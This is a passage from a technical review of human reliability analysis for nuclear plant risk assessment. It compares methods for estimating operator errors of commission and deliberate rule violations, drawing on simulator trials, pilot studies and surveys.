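These are screening values, meant to identify the errors that matter. If an error adds a lot to the plant's risk at its screening value, GRS recommends a more careful estimate by a panel that includes shift and training staff. The developers chose the values by judgement and supported the 0.01 with estimates from ASEP.

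Reer likes the simple scale because analysts don't have to invent a probability. But the method has no explicit rule for turning the 24 factors into a load level, so two analysts could agree on every factor and still choose different levels. Many of the factors also apply to almost any accident. The value of zero at level 1 is hard to defend, since the error at North Anna happened in conditions that would probably have looked harmless beforehand.

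CREAM (Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method), which Erik Hollnagel published in 1998, also uses a scale. In the basic version, an analyst rates nine working conditions, such as the available time and the quality of the procedures, and the ratings determine which of four "control modes" applies. The probability of failure is between 0.1 and 1 in the worst mode, "scrambled", and between 0.000005 and 0.01 in the best, "strategic". In the extended version, the analyst breaks the task into steps, chooses the most likely of 13 types of failure for each step, and adjusts that type's basic probability to reflect the working conditions. The analyst then takes the highest result as the probability of failure for the whole task.

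Hollnagel took the numbers from earlier publications, including THERP and HEART, and described them as first approximations. The result can depend mostly on which failure type the analyst chooses. The basic probability is 0.2 for a faulty diagnosis and 0.01 for a decision error, and ordinary conditions don't change either value. An analyst who is unsure which type fits a crew that stops injection could therefore be wrong by a factor of 20. Reer's larger objection is that CREAM mostly covers cases where the right action fails to happen. Someone who looks at the wrong gauge may then do something more harmful than doing nothing, but the analyst doesn't follow up the consequences.

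### MDTA: a complete calculation

The Korean method MDTA (Misdiagnosis Tree Analysis) is a useful comparison because its developers published a calculation that runs from the first misreading to the frequency of core damage. Reer reproduces the calculation for a small leak in which the crew wrongly stops high-pressure safety injection.

The calculation combines the probability that the crew misdiagnoses the accident, the probability of the wrong action given that diagnosis, and the probability that nobody corrects it. Analysts follow the diagnostic part of the emergency procedure and, at each decision, consider whether the physical behaviour of the plant, faulty instruments or a misread instruction could mislead the crew.

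In the example the crew mistakes the leak for an excessive steam demand event, in which too much steam leaves the steam generators. The likeliest path to this diagnosis has three elements:

- In about two-thirds of small leaks, the reactor water stays far enough below boiling to fit the wrong diagnosis (0.667).
- The steam generator pressure falls, as it always does in these leaks while injection is running (1).
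- The crew misinterprets a rule about the pressure in the containment building, which contains both "not" and "and" (0.006).

The product is 0.004, and other contributions bring the total to 6.44 × 10⁻³. The analysts assume that a crew with this diagnosis will certainly stop the pumps. There are two chances of recovery. Later steps in the procedure fail to correct the error with a probability of 0.2, and the shift technical advisor, who checks the plant's main safety functions separately from the crew, fails to do so with a probability of 0.1. This gives

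6.44 × 10⁻³ × 1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.29 × 10⁻⁴

Small leaks occur about 3 times in 1,000 reactor-years in this study, so the frequency of core damage by this route is

3 × 10⁻³ × 1.29 × 10⁻⁴ = 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ per year

or about once in 2.6 million reactor-years. The crew could also mistake the leak for an ordinary disturbance, but that adds only 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ per year.

For comparison, the study gives the injection system a probability of 6.24 × 10⁻⁴ of failing for technical reasons, so a small leak combined with such a failure would occur about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ times per year. The wrong stop is about a fifth as frequent as this combination, which ordinary studies already include. That is too frequent to ignore, and crews who know they face a technical failure have a better chance of coping than crews with the wrong diagnosis.

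The inputs vary in quality. The share of leaks that would mislead the crew comes from calculations of how the plant behaves, which other engineers can repeat. The probabilities of instrument failure come from reliability data. A pressure transmitter drifts high about 3.3 times in 10 million hours, and technicians test it every 18 months, so a failure between tests goes undetected for nine months on average. The probability that one transmitter is reading high at a given time is therefore about 0.002. Multiplying this by 0.1, a standard allowance for several failing together, gives 0.0002.

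The probabilities for misreading a rule have a weaker basis. They range from 0.0003 for a rule with one "and" or "or" to 0.016 for a rule that combines "not", "and" and "or". The developers took them from expert judgement and from an older method whose derivation is proprietary but whose figures seem to come from THERP. Without these misreadings, the probability of the wrong diagnosis would fall by about 96%, from 6.44 × 10⁻³ to 2.68 × 10⁻⁴. MDTA differs from the older methods in searching for misleading plant behaviour, which shows where a misreading can do damage, but its estimates of how often misreadings happen still rest largely on THERP-like numbers.

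Reer also notes that the analysts treat misreadings of the rules on pressurizer pressure and level as independent, which may make the result too optimistic. The recovery figures may be too optimistic as well. If the technical advisor missed the error half the time instead of one time in ten, because he or she shared the crew's belief, the frequency of core damage by this route would be five times higher.

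## What have trials of these methods shown, and do plant studies use them?

ATHEANA was first tried in 1997 at an American pressurized water reactor plant. The participants valued what they learned about how their crews might fail, but worried about how much work it took and whether the results were complete. Reviewers over the next two years also had mixed views, which a large simulator study in Norway later supported to some extent. Analysts who use these methods can often describe how a crew will go wrong, but they have much weaker grounds for the probabilities they assign.

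### What reviewers thought of ATHEANA

In June 1998 four specialists met for two days in Seattle to discuss a draft of the ATHEANA manual. The method's developers had asked them whether its basic ideas were sound and whether its instructions were good enough for the intended users. Forester, Ramey-Smith and colleagues report the comments and their replies in *Discussion of Comments from a Peer Review*. The reviewers included Erik Hollnagel, who developed CREAM, and Oliver Straeter of GRS. Their praise carries some weight because they had alternatives to offer.

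One reviewer wrote that no other published approach dealt with errors of commission so extensively. Another thought the real value lay in exploring how actions fail, which could improve training and procedures even without any probabilities. A third compared ATHEANA with older methods, which may identify a human action as important to the risk without explaining why or what to do about it. An ATHEANA analyst who can't find an error-forcing context has to stop. The reviewer meant this as praise, but stopping there also leaves the ordinary errors in Reer's objection out of the total.

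The criticisms were mostly about the method's cost and the probabilities it produced. One reviewer called the method "very cumbersome and presumably very costly" and the probabilities from the trial "unsubstantiated". The reviewers doubted that power companies would do so much work for the qualitative results alone, and expected different teams to reach different answers.

The developers accepted most of this. They admitted that they had no explicit process for handling dependence between actions, and that they did not yet know whether ATHEANA would find many errors that raised the calculated risk. They resisted a proposal for tables showing how much each factor raises the chance of error, because they thought factors mislead people in combination. That view is reasonable, but without such tables analysts have to rely even more on expert judgement.

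The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's outside advisers on reactor safety, reviewed the revised ATHEANA manual in late 1999. In its letter *NUREG-1624, Revision 1, "Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines"* (1999), the committee welcomed the shift of attention from human error to the situation. It considered the qualitative part advanced and already useful, but thought the quantitative part still needed significant development. HEART, which the manual offered as one source of probabilities, was several years older than ATHEANA, and nobody had adapted it.

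The manual's worked example of a fire did not convince the committee that ATHEANA improved enough on simpler methods to justify the extra effort. In that example, the analysts had not explicitly identified the error-forcing contexts. The committee asked for a screening process, so that teams would do the full search only for the actions that needed it, and for explicit treatment of safety culture. It also wanted ATHEANA to cover errors in routine work that can cause an accident, such as the one that drained coolant from the Wolf Creek reactor in Kansas in 1994. The expert elicitation in the 2007 guide addressed part of the criticism about numbers.

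Dougherty's *Human errors of commission revisited* tested an early ATHEANA example against a real event. In the example, false readings of pressure and water level lead a crew to stop safety injection during a small leak. On 3 July 1992, the Fort Calhoun reactor in Nebraska lost coolant through a safety valve that had failed to close. The pressure gauge on the front panel read too high, and the two gauges that could have exposed the fault were on a back panel the crew could not see. The crew shut down two of the three injection pumps, as the procedure directed for the readings they had, and the error had negligible consequences.

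Dougherty argued that such a situation is much less "forcing" than the ATHEANA team had supposed. Nineteen minutes into the event, a safety disc burst and coolant began entering the containment building, producing new signs of a leak. He found it hard to believe that operators would keep every pump off after that, and the core would take hours to melt. He is probably right about most crews who follow Fort Calhoun's procedures, since these call for restarting the pumps when the conditions for stopping them no longer hold. But the same kind of disc burst about 15 minutes into the Three Mile Island accident, and the crew did not connect it with a leak.

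Fort Calhoun also provides some evidence on independent checks. The MDTA analysts assumed that a shift technical advisor would correct a crew nine times out of ten. At Fort Calhoun, the advisor found that the gauge readings did not match and told the senior operator, who believed the panel operator instead because the two usually worked together.

### The Halden simulator study

The first major comparison of predictions with the performance of real crews took place in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. The NRC's final report, *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), covers 14 licensed crews who each worked through four simulated accidents. Thirteen teams of analysts used a range of methods to predict how likely the crews were to fail at 15 points. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the assessors evaluated the predictions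 before seeing how the crews had done.

The crews faced two types of accident, each with an ordinary and a complex version. In the first type, a tube breaks in a steam generator, and the crew has to find and isolate the leaking generator. The complex version removed the radiation readings that usually identify it, and 7 of the 14 crews failed the task. In the second type, the steam generators lose their water supply, and the crew has to start feed and bleed. Simulator problems left usable data from only 10 crews. All 10 succeeded in the ordinary version, but when two of the three level readings were false, 7 had not started feed and bleed by the time the generators ran dry.

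Even after the NRC set aside the highest and lowest prediction for each task, the rest typically spanned a factor of about 100 for the tube rupture and 10 for the loss of feedwater. Many predictions were too low for the hardest tasks. One team estimated a 0.02 probability of failure for the task that half the crews failed, largely because it assumed that a crew following a procedure no longer has to diagnose anything. No method's estimates were consistently too high or too low, so a regulator can't use any of them as a safe upper limit.

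The ATHEANA team described the crews' difficulties well in most of the harder tasks and less consistently in the easier ones. Its probabilities mostly matched the crews' results poorly for the tube rupture and very closely for the loss of feedwater. Between the two rounds, the team saw how its first predictions compared with the crews' results and adjusted its expectations. It also included a former trainer who could estimate, for example, 2 failures in 1,000 training sessions. The close match is therefore good evidence that experienced analysts can predict well with feedback, but weaker evidence for ATHEANA itself, especially as the team seemed to depart from the published steps.

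EDF's analysts, who used MERMOS, also described failures well, especially in the harder tasks. Most of their probabilities were compatible with the data, but they ranked the tasks less accurately, and their probabilities for easy and hard tasks were closer together than their own descriptions suggested.

Good descriptions did not lead to dependable numbers because neither method has a clear rule for converting a description into a probability. Experts consider the description and choose a value, and two panels that agree on every detail could choose quite different ones. In a related problem, some teams using other methods identified the right difficulties but left their probabilities almost unchanged.

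The NRC did not measure how much two teams using the same method would disagree, since nearly every method had only one team. Its doubts about reproducibility come from how analysts reached their numbers. A smaller follow-up on an American simulator used several teams per method to examine reproducibility. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes the follow-up's purpose as confirming and extending the Halden findings.

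The Halden data also can't settle which small probabilities are right. For the loss of feedwater, the NRC's statistical method gives an average estimate of

(number of failures + 0.5) ÷ (number of crews + 1)

With 7 failures among 10 crews, this is 7.5 ÷ 11, or about 0.68, with a narrow range around it. With no failures among 10 crews it is about 0.05, but the 90% range runs from 0.0002 to 0.17, so predictions of 0.001 and 0.1 would both be consistent with the result. Most errors in a PRA are expected to be rare, so a test of this size can show that analysts greatly underestimated the chance of failure on hard tasks, but little else.

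The evidence on errors of commission is even more limited. The failures the NRC describes are mainly failures to complete a necessary action in time. The organisers also told the teams which failures to analyse, so the trials only partly tested ATHEANA's search for misleading situations, which is the main reason to use the method.

Two other results bear on errors of commission. Crews with the same training and procedures responded in noticeably different ways, which weakens the idea that procedures keep crews on a few predictable paths. All 7 crews that were late with feed and bleed still started it before the core would have been damaged, although most teams had expected one failure to make the next much more likely. This is encouraging about recovery from delays, but recovery is harder when a crew has stopped the pumps on purpose.

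The NRC concluded that analysts should combine the best parts of several methods. It was already developing such a hybrid, IDHEAS, with EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, to reduce variation between analysts.

### Pilot studies at Swiss and Japanese plants

Researchers at PSI have applied CESA to three Swiss plants, one with a pressurized water reactor and two with boiling water reactors. Reer lists four errors from the first study, with probabilities that the analysts adapted from THERP.

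| Wrong action | Accident | Probability | What made it more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping safety injection | Loss of coolant | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | Stress |
| Throttling or stopping feedwater pumps and preventing their restart | Partial loss of a cooling-water system | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | A delayed equipment failure that makes readings misleading, and a habitual response |
| Shutting off the cooling water for the main coolant pumps | Loss of AC power | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | Stress |
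| Starting a main coolant pump | Partial loss of a cooling-water system | 1.2 × 10⁻² | A potentially misleading procedure, and the wish to prevent a steam bubble |

The last two errors can damage the seals around the pumps' shafts and create a new leak. Given the accident in question, starting a main coolant pump is almost 190 times as likely as stopping safety injection, the error made at Three Mile Island. An analyst who studied only the Three Mile Island error would have missed the more likely one.

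These probabilities don't show how much each error adds to the core damage frequency, which also depends on how often the accident happens. *Methods and Tools*, from the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI), concludes from the three pilots that a systematic treatment is feasible and that errors of commission "can be important contributors to the risk profile", but gives no percentage. PSI developed the method, and the probabilities in the first study came from THERP, so the pilots are reasonable evidence that the search works but much weaker evidence about the size of the risk. Most of the possible safety improvements that the pilots found were in procedures, according to He and colleagues.

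Analysts also tried ATHEANA on a Japanese reactor with a ruptured steam generator tube. They assumed in each case that false readings would lead half of all crews to the wrong action, so the differences come from how often the readings would be false:

- For the crew to stop auxiliary feedwater, all four water-level gauges had to fail, with a probability of 1.67 × 10⁻⁵.
- For the crew to close the relief valve while using it to lower the pressure, both pressure gauges or both level gauges had to fail, with a probability of 0.0016.
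- For the crew to close the relief valve during feed and bleed, one level gauge out of three had to fail, with a probability of 0.088.

The first and last figures differ by a factor of about 5,000, mostly because of the analysts' assumption about how many gauges it takes to mislead a crew. At Fort Calhoun, one false pressure gauge out of three was enough because the other two were out of sight. Assuming that all four gauges must fail therefore looks optimistic, unless the operators can easily see and compare them.

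### Four probabilities for stopping safety injection

Published estimates of the probability of stopping safety injection too early differ by a factor of about 185. Reer's review includes all four estimates in the table.

| Analysis | Accident | Probability | Credit for recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| French risk studies, 1990 | Loss of coolant | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes, from other readings and other staff |
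| Swiss pilot study, with THERP values | Loss of coolant | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes, from other readings and other staff |
| MDTA | Small leak that the crew misdiagnoses as an excessive steam demand | 1.29 × 10⁻⁴ | Yes, with a 0.02 chance that recovery fails |
| ATHEANA, base case | Small leak from a break in the pressurizer or the pipe that connects it to the reactor | 10⁻² | None for restarting the pumps in time |

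Most of the gap between the last two rows comes from recovery, meaning whether the crew would notice the mistake. Before credit for recovery, the MDTA figure is 6.44 × 10⁻³, which is close to ATHEANA's 10⁻². If the ATHEANA analysts had used the same 0.02 probability of failing to recover, their result would have been 2 × 10⁻⁴, about one and a half times the MDTA result.

The accidents differ too. The ATHEANA analysts assumed that one break in ten would be in the pressurizer or its connecting pipe, and that one crew in ten would then stop the pumps. For a leak through a safety valve stuck open at the top of the pressurizer, they put the probability at 0.1. For a relief valve broken in a way that makes the panel wrongly show it closed, they gave only 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, because they thought this fault very rare. The estimates within this method vary more than those in the table.

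The close agreement between the French and Swiss figures is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it appears. The French analysts had simulator data on how crews apply the procedure but took most of their recovery values from THERP, and the Swiss analysts used THERP for the whole calculation. MDTA also relies on THERP-like figures, so three of the four estimates share a source. If that source is too optimistic about recovery, all three estimates will be too low.

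Real events offer only a rough check. Crews at Davis-Besse, Three Mile Island and Fort Calhoun all reduced safety injection while coolant was escaping through a stuck-open valve, and one of the three did not restore it in time. That failure rate of one in three is far above 0.02, but the true rate for a modern crew is probably much lower, because analysts know these cases only because something went wrong, and plants rewrote their procedures after Three Mile Island. Nobody has enough data to say whether it is as low as 0.02.

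### What plants do and what regulators ask for

Little of this work had reached ordinary risk studies by 2017, when only 4 of 17 organisations in the survey by He and colleagues explicitly modelled post-accident errors of commission and their effects. Seven organisations considered errors of commission important, though three of these meant errors that start an accident. Four considered them of low importance, and six were unsure or had no information. Of the 18 organisations that replied, 12 thought the treatment of these errors should or could be better, but only 4 of those planned to improve it.

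The sample is small and not representative. Five of the replies came from Swedish or Finnish plant operators and two from the United States. No Swiss plant operator replied, nor did EDF's French parent company, although they have used CESA and MERMOS the most. The survey may therefore understate how far the methods have spread, but it is probably right about the typical plant.

Regulators had mostly not required more. The table is based on the editions that He and colleagues reviewed, and later editions may differ.

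| Document | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| NRC good practices (2005) | Address errors of commission in future studies. At a minimum, look for conditions that make them more likely |
| US standard for PRA (2008) | Nothing specific |
| IAEA technical document on PRA (2016) | Identify significant errors of commission after the initiating event |
| Swiss regulator's guideline (2009) | State whether the study has identified any. If so, discuss the consequences and possible countermeasures |
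| British regulator's guide to HRA (2015) | Consider plausible deviations from the expected accident, analyse opportunities for misdiagnosis systematically, and model the credible ones |

The British guide is the most demanding, and it also covers where the errors belong in the model. A misdiagnosis that changes the course of the accident normally goes in the event tree, while one that only leads the crew to switch off a system goes in the fault tree. The Swiss guideline mainly requires disclosure, so on a literal reading a plant could comply by reporting that it had identified no such errors. The Swedish and Finnish guidelines, like the American standard, had no specific requirement.

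The NRC's good practices are advice rather than regulation. Its *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) adds that an analysis may not need to satisfy all of them, depending on its purpose. An American plant could therefore omit errors of commission from its study and still have the NRC accept the study for a particular decision.

Reer explained in 2008 that guidelines did not require comprehensive treatment of errors of commission because the methods still had problems. Solving those problems requires large applications of the methods, but few plants will pay for an expensive analysis without a clear benefit, as ATHEANA's reviewers had predicted. The NRC's minimum, a search for conditions that make these errors more likely, is a cheaper way to start. This is the part of the methods that reviewers and the Halden results support best, and a plant can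 act on a misleading gauge or an ambiguous procedure without knowing the exact probability that it will mislead a crew.

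## Can deliberate rule-breaking be given a probability?

The crews at Halden were trying to follow their procedures, and the analysts predicted their failures on that basis. A technician who bypasses an interlock, a device that stops equipment from running in an unsafe state, knowingly breaks a rule. Analysts have estimated how often people do this much as they estimate other errors, using expert judgement and adjustment factors. Even if the resulting rate is correct on average, it may be badly wrong for the accident in which the rule matters.

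### Kinds of violation

*Bending The Rules* (Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, 2016), written for a 1998 conference, sorts violations by the reasons behind them. It also lists "unintentional" violations, by people who don't know or understand a rule, but those are errors as the term is used here.

| Kind | Why people do it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | The group has always done it and sees little risk | Drivers habitually exceed a speed limit |
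| Situational | The job or workplace makes the rule hard to follow | A railway worker stands between moving wagons because the coupling won't reach otherwise |
| Optimising | It relieves boredom, shows off skill or seems a better way to work | A ship's officer steers close to another vessel to show how well they handle the ship |
| Exceptional | Something very unusual has happened | A worker enters a tank full of fumes to rescue a colleague |

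The railway and ship examples come from the psychologist James Reason, who took up the subject after Chernobyl, before investigators withdrew several of the alleged violations there. Reason (2008) explains in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* that British Rail forbade its shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed one set against another. Some couplings were too short to connect unless the buffers were squeezed together, which happened only at the moment of contact, so a shunter who obeyed the rule could not join those wagons.

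Reason adds that people often find a situational violation easier than the proper method and carry on with it out of habit. So the rate of rule-breaking may hardly fall after a plant fixes the original problem, for instance by supplying longer couplings.

### How common violations are

Hudson and colleagues asked offshore workers in the North Sea whether they had broken rules recently and how they felt about it. About 30% had broken rules and didn't mind, and 14% had broken them and were unhappy to have done so. Another 34% had not broken any but would have had no great problem doing so. Only 22.5% had kept to the rules and disliked the idea of breaking them. A count of recent violations would therefore have missed the third of these workers who were ready to break rules if they had a reason.

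Reason describes a survey of about 4,000 people at a large petrochemical plant in north-west England. Around 80% used the written procedures for jobs critical to safety or quality, but only 30% did so when solving problems and 10% during maintenance. More than half of both operators and managers relied on "black books", informal notes that the workforce wrote and passed on to new colleagues. Working without the document isn't always a violation, since an experienced fitter may know the steps by heart. The maintenance figure is still a concern in PRA, because many of the hidden Category A failures begin during maintenance.

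Neither survey gives a probability that an analyst could use. Both count people who have broken a rule, while a human error probability is a rate per opportunity. A worker who broke a rule once last year therefore counts the same as one who breaks it every morning.

### What drives them

Hudson and colleagues tested two explanations on 182 offshore operators and supervisors. In their own model, four factors mattered most:

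- workers expected to have to bend the rules to get the job done
- they felt skilled enough to manage without following the procedure closely
- they saw opportunities for short cuts or better methods
- poor planning left them solving problems as they went along.

These factors explained 64% of the variance in rule-breaking between people. The rival model, which assumed that people break rules unless supervisors catch and punish them, explained only 20%. The two combined explained 67%.

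The survey can't show that enforcement makes little difference. Hudson and colleagues think supervision had little effect because the Shell companies in the study had already dealt with that problem. If everyone on a platform faces the same strict supervision, it can't account for differences between them, however much it restrains them all. The 64% is probably too high as well. People who have often bent the rules will expect to bend them again, so the expectation may partly result from the behaviour it is supposed to predict.

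The better-supported finding is that people break rules largely because of conditions in their work. In Mascini's (2005) study of a coke factory, *The Blameworthiness of Health and Safety Rule Violations*, workers' reasons for breaking rules cast doubt on the assumption that the rules were good and the rule-breakers wrong. Reason compares violating a rule to a calculation in which the benefits, such as saving time, are immediate and the bad consequences, such as an accident, seem remote. He would rather make the correct method quicker than stiffen the penalties. This helps analysts because deadlines, awkward procedures and missing tools are easier to observe than character.

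### INTENT: bounds from seven experts

The most direct attempt at probabilities came from the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory. In *INTENT*, Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (1992) wanted to quantify decisions that THERP mostly left out, even though it has a class of intentional errors. They found no such decisions in a database of nuclear error rates. They then reviewed more than 250 event reports from 1985 to 1990 for points where someone could form a wrong intention, and listed 20 errors. Some are violations, and others are mistakes such as a misdiagnosis.

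Seven specialists estimated the probability of each error twice, first with every working condition as good as possible and then with every condition severely degraded. The table shows six of the 20 results.

| Error | Best conditions | Worst conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvent a procedure, with potentially catastrophic consequences | 0.00006 | 0.075 |
| Circumvent a procedure, with minor consequences | 0.00033 | 0.086 |
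| Violate a procedure and reconfigure equipment | 0.00055 | 0.083 |
| Violate a procedure and use one's own formulas | 0.0016 | 0.047 |
| Tolerate an abnormal condition, with minor consequences | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Several failures with a common cause in poor safety culture | 0.0046 | 0.20 |

The probability in the top row is 1,250 times as high in the worst conditions as in the best. The experts also thought that the prospect of catastrophe makes circumvention about five times less likely in good conditions but makes almost no difference in the worst.

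To place a particular plant between the two bounds, the analyst rates 11 factors, such as training, supervision and safety culture, from 1 (bad) to 5 (good). Each rating is multiplied by a weight for the error in question, and the products add up to a score *x* between 100 and 500. The probability is then

P = exp[ (ln U + ln L)/2 + z × (ln U − ln L)/3.29 ]

- U and L are the experts' probabilities for the worst and best conditions.
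- z is the point on a standard normal curve with a fraction (500 − x)/400 of the curve below it, so a worse score gives a larger z.

Gertman and colleagues apply this to an imaginary plant whose staff have a history of working outside procedures. They estimate the probability that staff make their own rough calculations instead of using the official formulas. The score is 257, so the fraction is 0.6075 and z is 0.273. With U = 0.047 and L = 0.0016, the probability is about 0.011, or roughly one in 90.

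A plant in the middle of the scale, with a score of 300, would get an error probability of 0.0087. The probability for the plant with a record of ignoring procedures is only about 1.3 times as high, although the experts' bounds for this error differ by a factor of 29. The difference is small because a weighted average of 11 ratings seldom gets near either end of its scale. The formula assumes that scores from 100 to 500 are equally likely across plants, which can't be right if most plants are good at some things and bad at others.

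The worked example also uses the weights listed for error 4, although this violation is number 6 in the list of errors. The mismatch doesn't change the answer here. But safety culture gets its lowest weight for the error attributed to poor safety culture, so the errors and weights may be numbered differently. An analyst should check the numbering before using the two lists.

All the probabilities come from expert judgement, and Gertman and colleagues ask readers to treat them cautiously until field data replace them. They expected the data to take a long time to collect, because wrong actions that don't lead to a reportable event go unnoticed or unreported.

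### HEART: a factor of two

HEART, the method that some ATHEANA analysts used for their probabilities, treats the temptation to break rules as one influence among many. An analyst picks one of nine generic types of task, each with a basic failure probability, and raises it for any of 38 error-producing conditions. One condition is an incentive to use other, more dangerous procedures, for which Jerry Williams, who devised the method in the 1980s, set a maximum multiplier of 2. The adjustment is

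adjusted probability = basic probability × [(M − 1) × A + 1]

where M is the multiplier and A is the share of the full effect, from 0 to 1, that the analyst thinks applies. For a routine task with a basic probability of 0.02, a moderate incentive (A = 0.5) gives 0.03 and the strongest possible one gives 0.04.

By comparison, shortage of time can multiply the probability by 11 and unfamiliarity with the task by 17. A maximum of 2 seems low for an influence that can change how a whole shift works. One defence is that HEART estimates the chance of failing at a task, and people who take a dangerous short cut usually complete the task. By that reasoning, the factor also can't be used to estimate how often people break rules.

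Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, assessed about 25,000 papers and found 180 with data good enough to use. They changed six multipliers and kept the other 32, including this one. Being kept does not necessarily mean that the literature confirmed a multiplier, because they also kept those they found no evidence against. They relied on studies that measured errors under controlled conditions, and few of those are likely to have offered people a real reward for acting dangerously.

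### A model of removing barriers

A French and Dutch group started from the worker's choice instead of an error rate. In the model of Polet, Vanderhaegen and Wieringa (2002), in *Theory of Safety-Related Violations of System Barriers*, a worker who is deciding whether to get round a barrier weighs three things:

- the **cost**, which is the immediate effort of getting round it
- the **benefit**, such as saved time or easier work
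- the **possible deficit**, which is the harm that may follow once the barrier is gone.

Ignoring a sign or a written rule takes almost no effort, whereas guards and interlocks are built into the machine and take effort to remove. In field observations, workers ignored signs and rules more often than they removed guards and interlocks.

Their example is a worker cleaning the rollers of a printing press. The official method is to put on rubber gloves, press the emergency stop, clean and dry the visible part of the roller, release the stop, turn the roller a little and repeat. Workers could instead leave the gloves off and clean the roller while it turned. This saved 90 seconds, or 57% of the time, but exposed them to solvent and the risk of crushed hands.

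Polet and colleagues rated benefit, cost and deficit (the danger) as high or low and judged how likely a violation was for each of the eight combinations. Where they were unsure, they assumed the worst. As a result, the probability is "high" in all four cases with a high benefit and "low" in the other four, so cost and deficit have no effect on the rating. These ratings are acceptable for finding the barriers that need attention, but a PRA needs numerical probabilities.

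*Human Behaviour Analysis of Barrier Deviations Using a Benefit-Cost-Deficit Model* (Polet, Vanderhaegen and Millot, 2009) reports a later experiment in which operators of a railway simulator could choose whether to switch off its barriers. The operators balanced safety against productivity, workload and quality, and the model could predict their choices. Nobody can be hurt in a simulator, so the operators may have worried less about the deficit than they would on a real railway. The approach is still promising because it can predict what happens when the benefit changes, which neither INTENT's bounds nor HEART's multiplier can do directly.

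### Why a violation rate is less stable than an error rate

Slips also depend on circumstances, and HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, warns that human failure in general is not random. But a slip rate usually changes slowly, and the person making the slip gains nothing by it. If the printing company introduces a bonus for output, the worker will probably press the wrong button about as often as before, but the 90 seconds will now be worth money, though on a quiet night they may be worth nothing.

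Violations also spread, unlike slips, because colleagues copy a short cut that works. At the petrochemical plant, newcomers learned such methods from the black books. One impatient technician's short cut can become the normal way of doing the job without any change in the equipment or written procedures that an analyst would notice.

Records of violations are poor for the same reason. People have a motive to hide what they did, and a technician who reconnects an interlock before the inspection leaves no trace. Even honest answers may be wrong. Hudson and colleagues point out that a routine violation can become so familiar that people no longer think of it as breaking a rule.

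Violations also make other probabilities in the risk model less reliable. A worker who breaks a rule tends to assume that everyone else is following theirs, and so is unprotected when a colleague makes an ordinary slip, such as switching on the power at the wrong moment. Consistent with this, a survey of 1,656 drivers found that those who reported more violations had more accidents, after allowing for age, sex and exposure, whereas those who reported more errors or lapses did not. Speeding does no damage by itself, but it leaves less time to correct a misjudgement. An analyst who assumes that drivers keep to the legal speed will therefore overestimate their chance of recovery when they are speeding.

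### Two technicians and two interlocks

Suppose a machine is dangerous only if both of its interlocks are bypassed. A different technician looks after each interlock and bypasses it on 5% of shifts (an invented figure). How often are both bypassed?

| Pattern of bypassing | Each interlock | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| The technicians bypass independently | 5% | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% |
| 10% of shifts are rushed, and on those each technician bypasses half the time, independently | 5% | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5% |
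| Bypassing is shared practice, and both do it on the same shifts | 5% | 5% |

Shared practice makes the double bypass 20 times as frequent as it would be if the technicians acted independently. In the middle row, a deadline that affects both technicians makes it ten times as frequent, even if they never talk to each other. An auditor who measured each technician's rate perfectly would find 5% in all three cases.

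Accidents are more frequent still if faults tend to occur on the shifts when technicians bypass the interlocks. Suppose a fault that causes an accident unless at least one interlock is working occurs on one shift in 1,000. If faults are equally likely on every shift, the accident happens once in 400,000 shifts with independent bypassing and once in 20,000 with shared practice. If half of all faults happen on the rushed 5% of shifts when both technicians bypass, it happens once in 2,000 shifts, 200 times as often as the first estimate.

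### The case for treating violations like other errors

Many analysts would reply that this is an ordinary problem of dependence, which they already know how to handle. For the interlocks, the calculation is

P(both bypassed | fault) = Σ P(c | fault) × P(first bypassed | c) × P(second bypassed | first bypassed, c)

where *c* stands for the conditions on the shift, such as rushed or quiet, and the analyst adds up the results for all of them. THERP has a scale of dependence for exactly this purpose. At its "high" level, the second technician would bypass with a probability of (1 + 0.05)/2 = 0.525 once the first had done so, giving 2.6% for both. ATHEANA deals with mistakes in much the same way, by estimating how likely they are in a given context. *Using the BCD model for risk analysis* describes an extension of the barrier-removal model that adds organisational factors through an influence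 diagram, a chart of how decisions and circumstances affect one another.

Dougherty went further in a 1995 article, asking in its title whether human reliability analysis needs the concept of violation. According to Polet and colleagues, he thought of a violation as what people do when they judge the expected response to be inadequate, and of work-arounds as design flaws. On that view, an analyst should look for the inadequate procedure and estimate how people respond to it.

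This argument is arithmetically sound and is strongest for routine violations, which happen often enough to count. A 5% bypass rate would produce about 50 bypasses in 1,000 shifts, far more evidence than anyone has on crews stopping safety injection. Exceptional violations are as rare as the accidents that prompt them, so analysts would still have to guess their probability.

The analyst would need several kinds of data that plants seldom have:

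- **Every opportunity.** The record must include the shifts when technicians left the interlocks alone. Interlocks that log each bypass automatically would provide this, though a log can't detect an inspection that someone signed for and never did.
- **Both interlocks on one clock.** If bypassing is fully shared, 100 shifts would almost certainly include a double bypass, since the chance of seeing none is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. Independent bypassing would produce one only about every 400 shifts.
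- **Conditions at the time.** Staffing, deadlines and equipment faults all matter, especially on the shifts when the machine is most likely to need its interlocks.
- **Behaviour before and after a change.** Without this, nobody can say how far a new bonus or a stricter supervisor would move the rate.

Collecting the data may also change behaviour, because technicians who know that the interlock is logging them may stop bypassing it or find a way to bypass it without being recorded. Analysts then need to check the results later, but Vanderhaegen (2010), in *Human-error-based design of barriers and analysis of their uses*, says they rarely check their error probabilities. A plant that did all this could probably estimate routine bypassing better than most of the human errors already in its risk model, but it would have to collect new data whenever it changed the staffing, the deadlines or the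 bonus.

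## When is departing from a procedure the right thing to do?

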